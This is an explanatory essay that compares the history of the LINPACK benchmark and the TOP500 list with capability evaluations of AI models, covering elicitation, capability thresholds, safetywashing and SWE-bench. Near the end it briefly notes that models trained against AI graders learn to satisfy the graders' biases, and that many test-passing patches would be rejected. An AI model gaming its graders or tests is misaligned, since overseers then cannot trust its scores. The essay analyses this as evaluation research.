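# What supercomputer benchmarking history teaches about AI capability evaluations

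## LINPACK, the TOP500 list and tests of what AI models can do

The TOP500 list ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers by one test, the LINPACK benchmark, which measures how fast a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. Its editors have published it every June and November since 1993. A benchmark is a fixed task or set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. LINPACK is a proxy for how fast a supercomputer will do the work a laboratory buys it for, such as running climate models or simulating new materials. That speed is hard to measure before the machine is built, so the laboratory looks at a simpler number.

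Tests of AI models are proxies too. A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, and this reference mainly covers evaluations of abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers' safety policies set obligations that depend on the results, and several laws now draw on those policies. The oldest of these policies dates from 2023, whereas supercomputing has more than thirty years of experience with a test that money and prestige depend on.

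### What LINPACK computes

The task is to solve the equation Ax = b for x, a list of n unknown numbers. A is a table of known numbers (a matrix) with n rows and n columns, and b is a list of n known numbers. When n = 2, this is the school exercise of solving two equations with two unknowns. The benchmark's matrix is dense, meaning almost none of its entries are zero, and the program fills it with random values.

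The method is also the one from school. The program subtracts a multiple of the first equation from each equation below it to eliminate the first unknown. It does the same with the second equation and the second unknown, and continues until the last equation has only one unknown. Before each step it swaps rows to bring the largest available coefficient to the front, which is called partial pivoting and keeps rounding errors small. The multipliers form a lower triangle, L, and the remaining coefficients form an upper triangle, U, hence the name LU factorisation. The program then solves the last equation, puts that value into the equation above to find the next unknown, and works up to the first equation in the same way.

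The amount of arithmetic is easy to work out. To remove the first unknown, the program updates about n rows of about n entries, with one multiplication and one subtraction for each entry, or roughly 2n² operations. The next step works on a table one row and one column smaller. The sum 2n² + 2(n−1)² + 2(n−2)² + … comes to about (2/3)n³, and the final substitution adds 2n². The speed, as Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet (2002), in *The LINPACK Benchmark*, define it, is then

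speed = ((2/3)n³ + 2n²) / run time

in floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second, or flop/s. The operation count comes from the formula whatever the machine really did, so the list's rules have to exclude methods that reach the answer with less arithmetic. The program also puts its solution back into the equations and checks how far Ax lies from b. Cleve Moler, one of the authors of the original software, remarks in MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* that a large error at this stage has more than once exposed a fault in the hardware or the system.

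The current leader, LineShine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November, when the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). The June list's data file gives its problem size as n = 37,647,359 (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). A matrix of that size has about 1.4 × 10^15 entries and, at eight bytes each, fills 11.3 petabytes of memory. Solving the system takes (2/3)n³ ≈ 3.56 × 10^22 operations. LineShine's measured speed is 2,198 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s), so the run lasted about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours.

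### Measured speed and peak speed

Manufacturers also like to cite a machine's peak speed, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. They can calculate this without running a program. LineShine has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, and its official peak of 2,736 petaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* compares the peak to a "speed of light", a rate that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed. At peak speed, LineShine would have finished its run about 53 minutes sooner. It reached 80% of its peak, which is good compared with the other leading machines. The speeds in the table come from TOP500 (2026).

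| Machine | Measured speed (petaflop/s) | Peak speed (petaflop/s) | Measured as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% |

Ranked by peak speed, El Capitan would be first and LineShine second. Lockwood, who has run the test, calls peak speed poorly defined because it depends on how the person running the benchmark interprets a chip's theoretical maximum. Another advantage of measured speed is that the machine has to work. The TOP500 editors report seeing many new systems that were too unstable to run LINPACK at all.

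### From a timing table to a world ranking

LINPACK was a software package before it became a benchmark. In the 1970s its developers asked roughly two dozen universities and laboratories to try the package on their mainframes and time two of its routines on a system of 100 equations. By Moler's account, almost half the machines needed a second or more. The DEC-10 at Yale could not hold the problem in memory, so the developers had to use 75 equations and extrapolate. The fastest machine, a newly installed Cray-1 at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, ran at 14 million floating-point operations per second (flop/s).

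The timings, for 23 computers, appeared in 1979 as an appendix to the LINPACK user's guide. Readers could use them to estimate how long their own problems would take. The work grows with the cube of the number of equations, so solving 1,000 equations would take about a thousand times as long as solving 100. At this stage the test measured the same work its users needed to do, which was solving linear equations. Jack Dongarra, who co-wrote the package, went on collecting results, "more as a hobby than anything else", as he and his colleagues put it, and by 2002 had them for more than 1,300 systems.

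Meanwhile, from 1986, Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim published yearly counts of supercomputers by manufacturer. These made sense as long as "supercomputer" meant a vector machine (one that applies the same operation to a whole row of numbers) from Cray or a few rivals. By the end of the decade there were also small vector machines and massively parallel machines with hundreds or thousands of processors, so a simple count wasn't very informative. Meuer and a colleague, Erich Strohmaier, stopped trying to define a supercomputer and decided to list the most powerful machines instead. They chose 500 because their earlier surveys had found more than 500 but fewer than 1,000 large vector systems, according to Strohmaier in *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*.

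They still needed a measure of power. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, explain that they insisted on measured speeds to keep out manufacturers' often "outlandish" estimates for systems that did not work reliably or did not exist. They chose LINPACK largely because results for it were already available. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks, a set of tests closer to real applications, had enough results to rank at most 40% of the machines. A Thinking Machines CM-5 at Los Alamos led the first list, in June 1993, with 59.7 gigaflop/s (billions of flop/s), according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, which makes LineShine about 37 million times as fast.

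A single number suited buyers, governments and the press. Buyers got a measured figure that they could compare across machines of very different design, and governments got a race they could win. TOP500's editors say they keep to one benchmark because it is the easiest way to get manufacturers, countries and sites to compete, and they consider that competition extremely important for the list's acceptance. The press got headlines such as Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), about LineShine. The experts in that report, however, took the result mainly as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can build its own computing systems.

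The editors never claimed that the number covers everything. They complain that politicians treat a machine's rank as valid for all applications, and they tell computing centres to choose machines by running their own tests. Some buyers evidently relied on the one number anyway. *Confessions of an Accidental Benchmarker*, a set of 2013 conference slides by Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux, lists such purchases among the bad things about the benchmark.

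### How an AI capability evaluation works

An evaluation of an AI model has more inputs than a LINPACK run, and the tester has to choose them all. To test hacking ability, the tester picks a version of the model and a set of tasks, for example fifty small computer networks, each with a secret string of characters hidden on a protected server. The model also needs tools, such as a command line and perhaps some standard hacking software, and a computing budget that limits how much text it may produce or how many times it may try. Finally, the tester needs a grader to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A short program can check whether the model found the string, but an expert or another AI model has to grade a written plan for a laboratory procedure. Some questions also require human subjects, as in an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

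The result is usually a success rate, such as 30 tasks solved out of 50. This rate depends on the whole test setup, and changing any input can change it a lot. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the task at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The same task can therefore look nearly impossible or easy for the same model, depending on whether testers allow one attempt or 50. Testers use the term "elicitation" for their efforts to draw out a model's full ability. It covers the budget, better tools, better prompts and sometimes extra training.

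LINPACK results also depend on effort, since engineers tune the software to each machine. But a flop/s has a meaning outside the test, whereas a score of 60% on fifty hacking tasks describes only those tasks, and a model that scores 60% is not clearly twice as able as one that scores 30%. AI testers also have no counterpart to peak speed. When Aurora reaches 51% of its peak, its owners know that almost half of its arithmetic capacity went unused. Nobody can calculate from a model's design how many tasks it would solve with perfect elicitation, so if it solves 30%, the shortfall could be anywhere from nothing to most of what the model can do.

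### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each kind of harm it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards are needed.

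A TOP500 rank comes from sorting scores, but these definitions describe real-world harm in words. To decide whether a success rate on hacking tasks shows that a model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", somebody has to judge how the tasks relate to real attacks, who would carry out those attacks and what they could already do without the model. Developers sometimes act before the answer is clear. OpenAI says that in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. It says it is applying the same principle to the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

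Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first tied test results more closely to consequences. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes how the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, paired capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. If the protections for the next level were not ready in time, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment. The company revised the policy several times from 2024 on and released a substantially rewritten version, 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a chapter on risk reports and their external review, and covers the AI Safety Levels in an appendix. Evaluation results now feed into a broader written argument about risk. They still matter legally, because according to GovAI, policies of this kind have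 been a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Two questions and the errors that matter for each

A computer buyer wants to know how fast a machine will do the buyer's work, while a risk evaluator wants to know whether a model can do harm. A score that overstates or understates what it is meant to measure can mislead either of them, but the consequences are very different in the two cases.

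A laboratory buying a supercomputer usually loses more from a benchmark score that is too high than from one that is too low. With a score that is too high, it can spend its budget on a machine that runs LINPACK fast but climate models slowly, and then have to use that machine for years. A score that is too low may lead it to buy the second-best machine instead of the best. That error also tends not to last, because the manufacturer wants the sale and has reason to tune the software and rerun the test until the score rises.

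In a risk evaluation, a score that is too high also does harm. The developer delays a release or adds restrictions that the model did not need, and a biologist with a legitimate question gets a refusal. The developer can undo most of this when better evidence comes in. If the score is too low, the developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needed. Nobody can undo an attack afterwards, or recall the model if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

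Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, M the loss from missing it and F the loss from needless safeguards. Adding safeguards gives the lower expected loss when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two losses are equal, the developer should add safeguards when p is above 50%. If M is 99 times F, the threshold falls to 1%. Nobody knows M or F precisely, but for the harms in these policies M is plausibly far larger, so a test result of "probably not dangerous" does not settle whether to add safeguards.

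AI developers also have less reason to correct a low score than computer manufacturers, who profit from high ones. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings a developer obligations and delay, so a low score serves its commercial interest. Low scores can also occur without dishonesty, because a tester who runs short of time or gives the model poor tools will get one by accident.

A poor LINPACK score is better evidence of a computer's limits than a failed evaluation is of an AI model's. The TOP500 editors know of no realistic application that gets closer to a machine's peak performance than LINPACK does, so a buyer can treat the score as a rough ceiling. Dongarra and colleagues warn that a machine that does poorly on LINPACK will probably disappoint on real applications too. Risk evaluators need a ceiling even more, because they want some assurance that the model can do no more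 than the test found. But while a success proves that the model has an ability, a failure shows only that the tools, prompts and attempts used did not bring it out. Evaluators can get stronger evidence by testing a step that is easier than the harm itself and that any attacker would have to master, since a model that cannot manage the step is unlikely to manage the whole. This works only if they have tried hard to make the model succeed. A rule against tuning for the test can protect a computer buyer from an inflated score, but in an AI evaluation it could hide a dangerous ability.

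## How a score stops predicting the work that matters

A benchmark can become a worse proxy even if nobody cheats, because machines change while the test stays the same. The test may end up measuring a part of the job that no longer limits real work. *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (Dongarra and Heroux, 2013) describes how this happened to LINPACK. In the early 1990s, a machine's LINPACK ranking was a good guide to how it would rank on full scientific programs, so a manufacturer who built for a better score also built a better computer. Twenty years later, Dongarra and Heroux judged that the test's relevance as a proxy for application performance had "become very low", and they expected the gap between LINPACK scores and application performance to widen.

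### Arithmetic became cheap and moving data did not

In the late 1970s, when the first LINPACK timings came in, floating-point operations were slow compared with fetching the numbers from memory, as Dongarra, Luszczek and Heroux (2014) point out in *Toward a New (Another) Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*. Anyone who knew how many operations a program needed, and how many the machine could do per second, could make a fair estimate of the running time.

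Over the following decades processors sped up much more than the memory that feeds them. Dongarra (2016) calculates in *An Overview of High Performance Computing and Benchmark Changes for the Future* that a processor core could do 2,672 operations in the 167 clock cycles it spends waiting for data. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to running time, and a program that does more arithmetic can finish sooner. Dongarra's example is the singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts. The usual first stage takes about (8/3)n³ operations. A newer method takes (10/3)n³, which is 25% more, but it does most of them on data already on the chip, and it ran 1.8 to 6 times faster on a 16-core machine.

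LINPACK changed too, becoming less sensitive to slow memory. The original program moved data about as often as it calculated, and both grew with the cube of n, the number of equations. HPL, the version for parallel machines, still does about n³ operations but moves only about n² numbers. The elimination takes (2/3)n³ operations, or (2/3)n for each entry of the matrix. That is 67 operations per entry for the original 100 equations and about 25 million for the 37.6 million equations that LineShine solved. A machine with slow memory can therefore do well on HPL, because it performs so many operations on each number it fetches.

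### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned the problem into a formula that fits on one line:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The roofline model limits a program's speed to the lower of the processor's peak speed and memory bandwidth multiplied by operations per byte. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that main memory can deliver to the processor. Operations per byte is how much arithmetic the program does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Memory sets the limit for a program that does little arithmetic per byte, while the arithmetic units set it for a program that does a lot. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the limit is a sloping line that turns flat at the top, which gives the model its name. The corner, called the ridge point, lies at peak speed divided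 by bandwidth. A program to the left of it cannot reach peak speed, however well someone writes it.

The ridge point rises when a manufacturer improves only the arithmetic, as Williams and colleagues show with two AMD processors. The Opteron X2 had two cores and its successor, the X4, had four. Each new core could also do twice as much arithmetic per cycle, so the peak speed rose slightly more than fourfold. Both processors fitted the same socket and had the same connections to memory, so the ridge point moved from about 1 operation per byte to 4.4. A program that does 10 operations per byte could run four times as fast on the X4, but one that does a quarter of an operation per byte would run no faster. Williams and colleagues tested four scientific kernels (small computations cut out of real programs) on four processors. The kernels did between 0.25 and 1.64 operations per byte, with a median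 of 0.60.

The same calculation works for a current accelerator, a chip with very many simple arithmetic units. AMD lists the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, with a peak of 61.3 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 flop/s) in ordinary double-precision arithmetic and a memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second. Its ridge point is 61.3 / 5.3, or 11.6 operations per byte.

The first example is multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector, the central step in many simulations of air, water, heat or stress. The program stores only the nonzero entries. Each takes 8 bytes for its value and usually 4 for its column number, and the program uses it once, for one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 operations per 12 bytes, or about 0.17 per byte, so memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second limits the chip to about 0.9 teraflop/s (5.3 × 0.17).

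Multiplying two dense matrices, which is most of LINPACK's work, allows more operations per byte because the program can use every number many times. It cuts the matrices into square blocks of b rows and b columns that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. For each pair of blocks, it loads 2b² numbers, or 16b² bytes, and does 2b³ operations with them. That is b/8 operations per byte, or 25 when b = 200, which is well to the right of the ridge point.

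| Computation | Operations per byte | Upper limit on an MI300A (teraflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| Updating a grid from neighbouring points | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4% |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | 1.64 | 8.7 | 14% |
| Dense matrix times matrix, blocks of 200 | 25 | 61.3 | 100% |

The middle two rows use the highest values that Williams and colleagues give for those kernels. The MI300A also has units for matrix arithmetic with twice the peak speed, and the sparse product reaches only 0.7% of that peak.

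Real programs usually stay below these upper limits, but measurements follow the same pattern. Dongarra timed three basic operations on an Intel Xeon Phi, a 68-core processor with a peak of 2,662 gigaflop/s. Multiplying two dense matrices ran at 2,100 gigaflop/s (79% of peak), multiplying a matrix by a vector at 80 gigaflop/s (3%), and adding a multiple of one vector to another at 35 gigaflop/s (1.3%). A buyer who expected the first speed from the other two operations would overestimate them by factors of 26 and 60.

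### The programs LINPACK stopped representing

Dongarra and Heroux sort the computations in scientific programs into two types. Type 1 patterns, which LINPACK uses, include dense matrix multiplication and similar operations. They read memory in long, orderly runs and do a lot of arithmetic on each number they read. Type 2 patterns do little arithmetic per number, jump around in memory and often have to finish one small step before they can start the next. Programs that solve differential equations, which include most simulations of physical systems, contain plenty of Type 2. A machine that handles both types well will run most programs well, but LINPACK tests only Type 1.

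Accelerators made this a practical problem because they are far better than ordinary processors at Type 1 but have a much smaller advantage at Type 2. Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took first place on the list in November 2012. Each of its 18,688 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) combined a 16-core processor and 32 gigabytes of memory with a graphics processor, or GPU, that had 6 gigabytes of its own. In the LINPACK run, the GPUs did all the arithmetic and held all the data, so 32 of every 38 gigabytes of memory contributed nothing to the result. The ordinary processors only supported the GPUs. Scientists who moved a program to Titan, by contrast, typically ran all of it on the ordinary processors at first and shifted suitable parts to the GPUs later.

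William Kramer of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois studied 13 years of machines at NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley. He compared the speeds submitted to the Top500 list with the speeds NERSC measured on its own set of applications. *Is There a Life After the Top500?* (Kramer, 2012) reports that the two "do not correlate well". The comparison covers only one centre's machines, and Kramer was campaigning against the list, but Dongarra and Heroux, who wanted to keep it, came to the same view.

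A broader set of tests doesn't necessarily stay useful longer. Kramer cites an analysis by Horst Simon and Erich Strohmaier of the eight NAS Parallel Benchmarks, the suite closer to real applications. Within two generations of hardware, only three of the eight still showed statistically significant differences between machines. Kramer guesses that designers had improved their machines for these widely used tests until most of the tests showed the same thing. If so, a fixed benchmark becomes less informative as designers optimize for it, and its owner has to keep replacing the tests that no longer distinguish machines.

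### Buying for the rank

A score that has drifted away from real work does harm when buyers base their spending on it. Kramer was a director of Blue Waters, a supercomputer that NCSA was building with money from the US National Science Foundation. In the column *Top problems with the TOP500*, Kramer (2012) describes a machine NCSA could have bought instead. It would have had 3 to 4 times the peak speed for the same cost, but only by using GPU nodes throughout, with very little memory and extremely small storage. In Kramer's view, it would almost certainly have topped the TOP500 list, but many research teams would have found it very hard to program, and some applications would not have run on it at all.

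The real Blue Waters had 22,640 nodes with ordinary processors and 3,072 with GPUs, 1.5 petabytes of memory and 26 petabytes of usable disk space. Much of the money spent on memory and disks does not raise a LINPACK score. LINPACK barely uses the disks, and the roofline formula shows that faster memory soon stops helping because LINPACK does so much arithmetic per byte. An earthquake simulation may need both the disks and the faster memory. A buyer who wants the highest score on a fixed budget will therefore spend less on storage and memory and more on arithmetic units. Kramer says that several centres did this, some of them with very large machines.

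NCSA ran LINPACK on Blue Waters because the contract required it, and Kramer says the result was very good. But with the National Science Foundation's agreement, NCSA did not submit the result to the TOP500 list in November 2012 and announced that it never would. *Blue Waters Opts Out of TOP500* (Trader, 2012) calls this the first time a supercomputer for open science had opted out this way, although an unknown number of secret and commercial machines also stay off the list. NCSA instead judged the machine by its users' own programs.

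Kramer's counterfactual is weak in one respect. In the interview with Trader and on the slides, Kramer maintains that the alternative machine could have stayed in first place for several editions of the list. Titan led in November 2012 with 17.6 petaflop/s, but Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou reached 33.9 only seven months later, and without the unpublished result, nobody outside the project can work out whether Blue Waters would have beaten it. The argument about the budget would hold even if the first place had lasted only half a year.

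Ranking a machine also uses up computing time. To get a high speed, the operators have to fill the memory with the largest matrix that fits. An n-by-n matrix takes memory proportional to n², but the work grows with n³, so runs get longer as machines get more memory. On a Cray with about 39,000 cores at NERSC, one run occupied the whole machine for 17 to 20 hours, and according to Kramer a large site may need five to ten runs to get a good one. Kramer estimates that getting a place on the June 2012 list would have taken up 4% to 8% of the useful time of an early version of Blue Waters. The engineers' tuning for LINPACK is mostly of no use afterwards, whereas improving a scientific program helps the scientists who run it.

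A high rank may mainly reflect a large budget. Kramer estimates that Japan's Earth Simulator, which led the list from 2002 to 2004, may have cost 5 to 10 times as much as the second-place machine.

### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016 a Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflop/s, almost three times the speed of the previous leader. It reached 74% of its peak, a higher share than Titan or Tianhe-2, and used less electricity than Tianhe-2. In *Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer makes its appearance*, Dongarra (2016) calls the result impressive but identifies slow memory and a modest network between the nodes as weaknesses.

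Each of the 40,960 nodes had one processor with a peak of about 3.06 teraflop/s and a memory bandwidth of 136.5 gigabytes per second. Dongarra's technical report calculates that the processor could perform 22.4 operations in the time it took to move one byte to or from memory, against 7.2 for Intel's newest Xeon Phi at the time. The machine also had only 1.31 petabytes of memory, slightly less than Japan's K computer, which ran LINPACK at about a ninth of the speed. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, adds that the cores had almost no cache, the fast memory that reduces how often a processor must use main memory, and that the machine would have drawn considerably more power with a more reasonable amount of memory. Limiting the memory therefore helped the machine set records for both speed and efficiency.

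Lockwood (2016), in *An uninformed perspective on TaihuLight's design*, argued that the machine seemed built to top the Top500 list rather than to solve scientific problems. He considered a program that performs 5.3 operations per byte read from or written to memory, which is more than most programs perform and just enough to keep one of Titan's GPUs fully busy. TaihuLight's processor would run that program at only about a quarter of its peak speed because its memory could not supply data fast enough.

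Three teams had by then run large simulations on nearly the whole machine, and Dongarra gave their speeds in an interview with SC16 (2016), that year's supercomputing conference. Two programs, one for waves on the ocean surface and one for the separation of mixed materials, ran at 30 to 40 petaflop/s. They use explicit methods, which calculate each new state directly from the one before. The third, a model of the atmosphere, ran at around 1.5 petaflop/s, about 1% of peak. It uses an implicit method, which solves a large system of equations at every step. The roofline limit for a sparse matrix-vector product on the whole machine is 40,960 × 136.5 / 6 gigaflop/s, or 0.93 petaflop/s, so one would expect a speed of roughly this size from the machine's design.

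One machine thus delivered 93, 35 or 1.5 petaflop/s depending on the program. The atmosphere model may still have been a good use of the machine despite its low figure, because implicit methods can take much longer steps through simulated time and so may finish first while doing less arithmetic per second. But a weather service that expected its own code to run at anything near 93 petaflop/s would have been disappointed. TaihuLight was more than five times as fast as Titan on LINPACK but only 15% faster on HPCG, a test built on sparse equations.

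It is harder to say whether the designers were chasing the rank. Dongarra takes the large simulations as evidence that TaihuLight is "not just a stunt machine". Rupp sees its chip as continuing a general trend, with Intel's and Nvidia's processors of the time already at 8 to 10 operations per byte, or about 26 for a Xeon Phi using its slower main memory. The MI300A's 11.6, or 23 with its matrix units, is consistent with that trend. The US government had also blocked sales of Intel's chips to several Chinese centres in 2015, and the Chinese designers may not have been able to get fast memory. A design can suit LINPACK because of ambition, cost or the parts available, and the score does not show which.

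### The case for keeping the test

Dongarra and Heroux did not propose dropping LINPACK, which they valued as a stress test and as a record of progress going back decades. The test requires the largest machines to run at full speed for hours without a fault. Such a long record loses much of its value if the test changes partway through. They also thought people outside the field could understand LINPACK, which helps when the field needs funding.

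Dongarra and Heroux added that Type 1 patterns are still common in real programs and may become more so, because researchers are redesigning applications to use them. Users adapt their work to what a machine does well, and when enough of them do, an unrepresentative test becomes somewhat more representative again. The drawback is that a method that suits the hardware isn't always the best one for the science. Dongarra and Heroux also expected most applications to keep some Type 2 patterns whatever the researchers did.

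Kramer disputes the value of the historical record. Some machines enter the list six months or more before scientists can use them, and some never reach that stage. In Kramer's opinion, government budgets and the number of transistors on a chip would show the same progress without occupying the machines. Dense matrices are one of nine columns in Kramer's chart of the demands that different sciences make on a computer, and the others include grids, sparse matrices and heavy use of storage. Still, Kramer told Trader that LINPACK is good as a focused test and that lists are good too, and objected only to using a simple benchmark to measure how useful a machine is.

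Michael Resch, the director of the HLRS supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, accepted Kramer's description of the damage but blamed the centres. In a reply that insideHPC's *Resch* quotes, he wrote that the centres have to change, and that those which still buy for a high rank will lose their users. Resch has a point, because centres choose their own machines, but they depend on politicians and funding agencies who look at the rank. Kramer said that many colleagues complained about the list in the hallways and then added, "but I have to do it". A centre can stop pursuing rank once its funders want something else. NCSA could refuse because its funder had defined success from the start as the speed of six scientific applications.

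### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

AI models have no roofline formula, so researchers have to compare test results with something else. They have used one such comparison to check whether benchmarks meant to measure safety or good behavior reflect anything besides a model's general capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put every test on the same scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, and took this sum as each model's general capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest.

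Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which for m models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100%, and unrelated ones about 0%. They also repeated the comparison with the amount of computation that went into training each model, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26.

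| Benchmark | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Developers have used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what its users want. MT-Bench puts 80 questions to a model in conversation and has another model grade the answers. In Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. MT-Bench scores had a 78.7% correlation with ability across 26 models, which means that a model's two ranks typically differ by about five places. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. MT-Bench thus behaved much like another test of ability. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer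 could train a larger model, watch such a score rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

Their data deserve some caution because the models all date from 2024 or earlier and vary widely in size, from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over a hundred billion. With a range that wide, almost any test on which a tiny model produces nonsense will correlate with ability. The correlation could be much weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer together. People also prefer competent answers, so it isn't surprising that votes for the better answer favour the abler model. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low, and note that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because it may measure something irrelevant or just noise.

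Later literature has discussed this concern more than it has tested it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies written by European Commission researchers, lists safetywashing among the recently discovered problems with AI benchmarks. It cites the measurements by Ren and colleagues but does not repeat them on newer models. The review also shows that the concern now has practical consequences, because regulators rely on benchmarks under the EU's AI Act when they decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

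LINPACK scores correlated only weakly with the performance they were meant to represent, whereas scores on the alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, which they were supposed to be distinct from. A correlation with general capability is not in itself a flaw in a test of dangerous abilities. A model that is better at nearly everything will probably also be better at finding holes in software, and a hacking test ought to show it. The correlation matters when a developer cites a score as evidence that its safeguards have improved, when that score would have risen with general capability anyway.

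### Coding scores and finished software

Software allows a more direct comparison, because someone has to accept the finished code and want it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the program, and gets the point if the patch passes the project's automated tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go in, to review patches that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after adjusting for some inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. An automated test checks whether the program gives the right output in the cases its author thought of. A maintainer also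 considers whether the patch breaks something else, fits the way the project is written, and will make sense to the next person who reads it.

If half the passing patches are acceptable, a model that scores 60% has solved only 30% of the problems to a maintainer's satisfaction. Someone choosing between two models can still use the scores if the same fraction holds for both, because the better model will still rank higher. But someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job without supervision needs to know how many problems it solves acceptably, and the score is twice that number. The models in the study came out between 2024 and late 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. They also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get the maintainer's comments and try again. The study shows a gap between passing a test and producing an acceptable patch, but it doesn't show that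 the models were unable to close it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI tools affect the software that reaches the public. MIT Sloan described their results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Although coding activity is not a benchmark score, a company might use it to judge its AI tools, and here too most of the gain disappeared before the final product.

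A simple calculation shows how this can happen without anything being wrong with the code. Suppose that writing code takes a share s of the work that goes into a release, and that AI makes this part k times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The speed of the whole rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers have used since the 1960s to calculate how much speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole. With k = 2.8, an increase of 180%, the formula gives a factor of 1.3 when s is about 36%. The figures could therefore mean that coding makes up a little over a third of the work and people still decide what to build, review the changes and deal with users at their old pace. They could also mean that much of the additional code has little value. Totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. AI tools for reviewing and planning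 would bring the rest of the gain in the first case, but might not in the second.

### Why automatically graded tasks pull ahead

In supercomputing, the score became a worse predictor of the work that matters because arithmetic improved faster than memory. AI training has a similar imbalance, which comes from the cost of grading. Developers improve models at tasks such as coding and mathematics largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This requires an enormous number of graded attempts, so it works best where grading is fast and cheap.

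If automated tests take one minute per attempt, a thousand computers can grade a million attempts at programming tasks in under 17 hours. If a maintainer needs 20 minutes per attempt, grading them all takes about 333,000 hours, or around 170 years of full-time work. Many developers use AI models as graders instead, but such a grader has biases, and training will teach the model to satisfy them. Developers therefore put the most training effort into tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. These tasks are also the easiest to turn into a benchmark, for the same reason. Such a benchmark samples the kinds of tasks on which models have improved the most, even if the developer has never trained on the benchmark itself.

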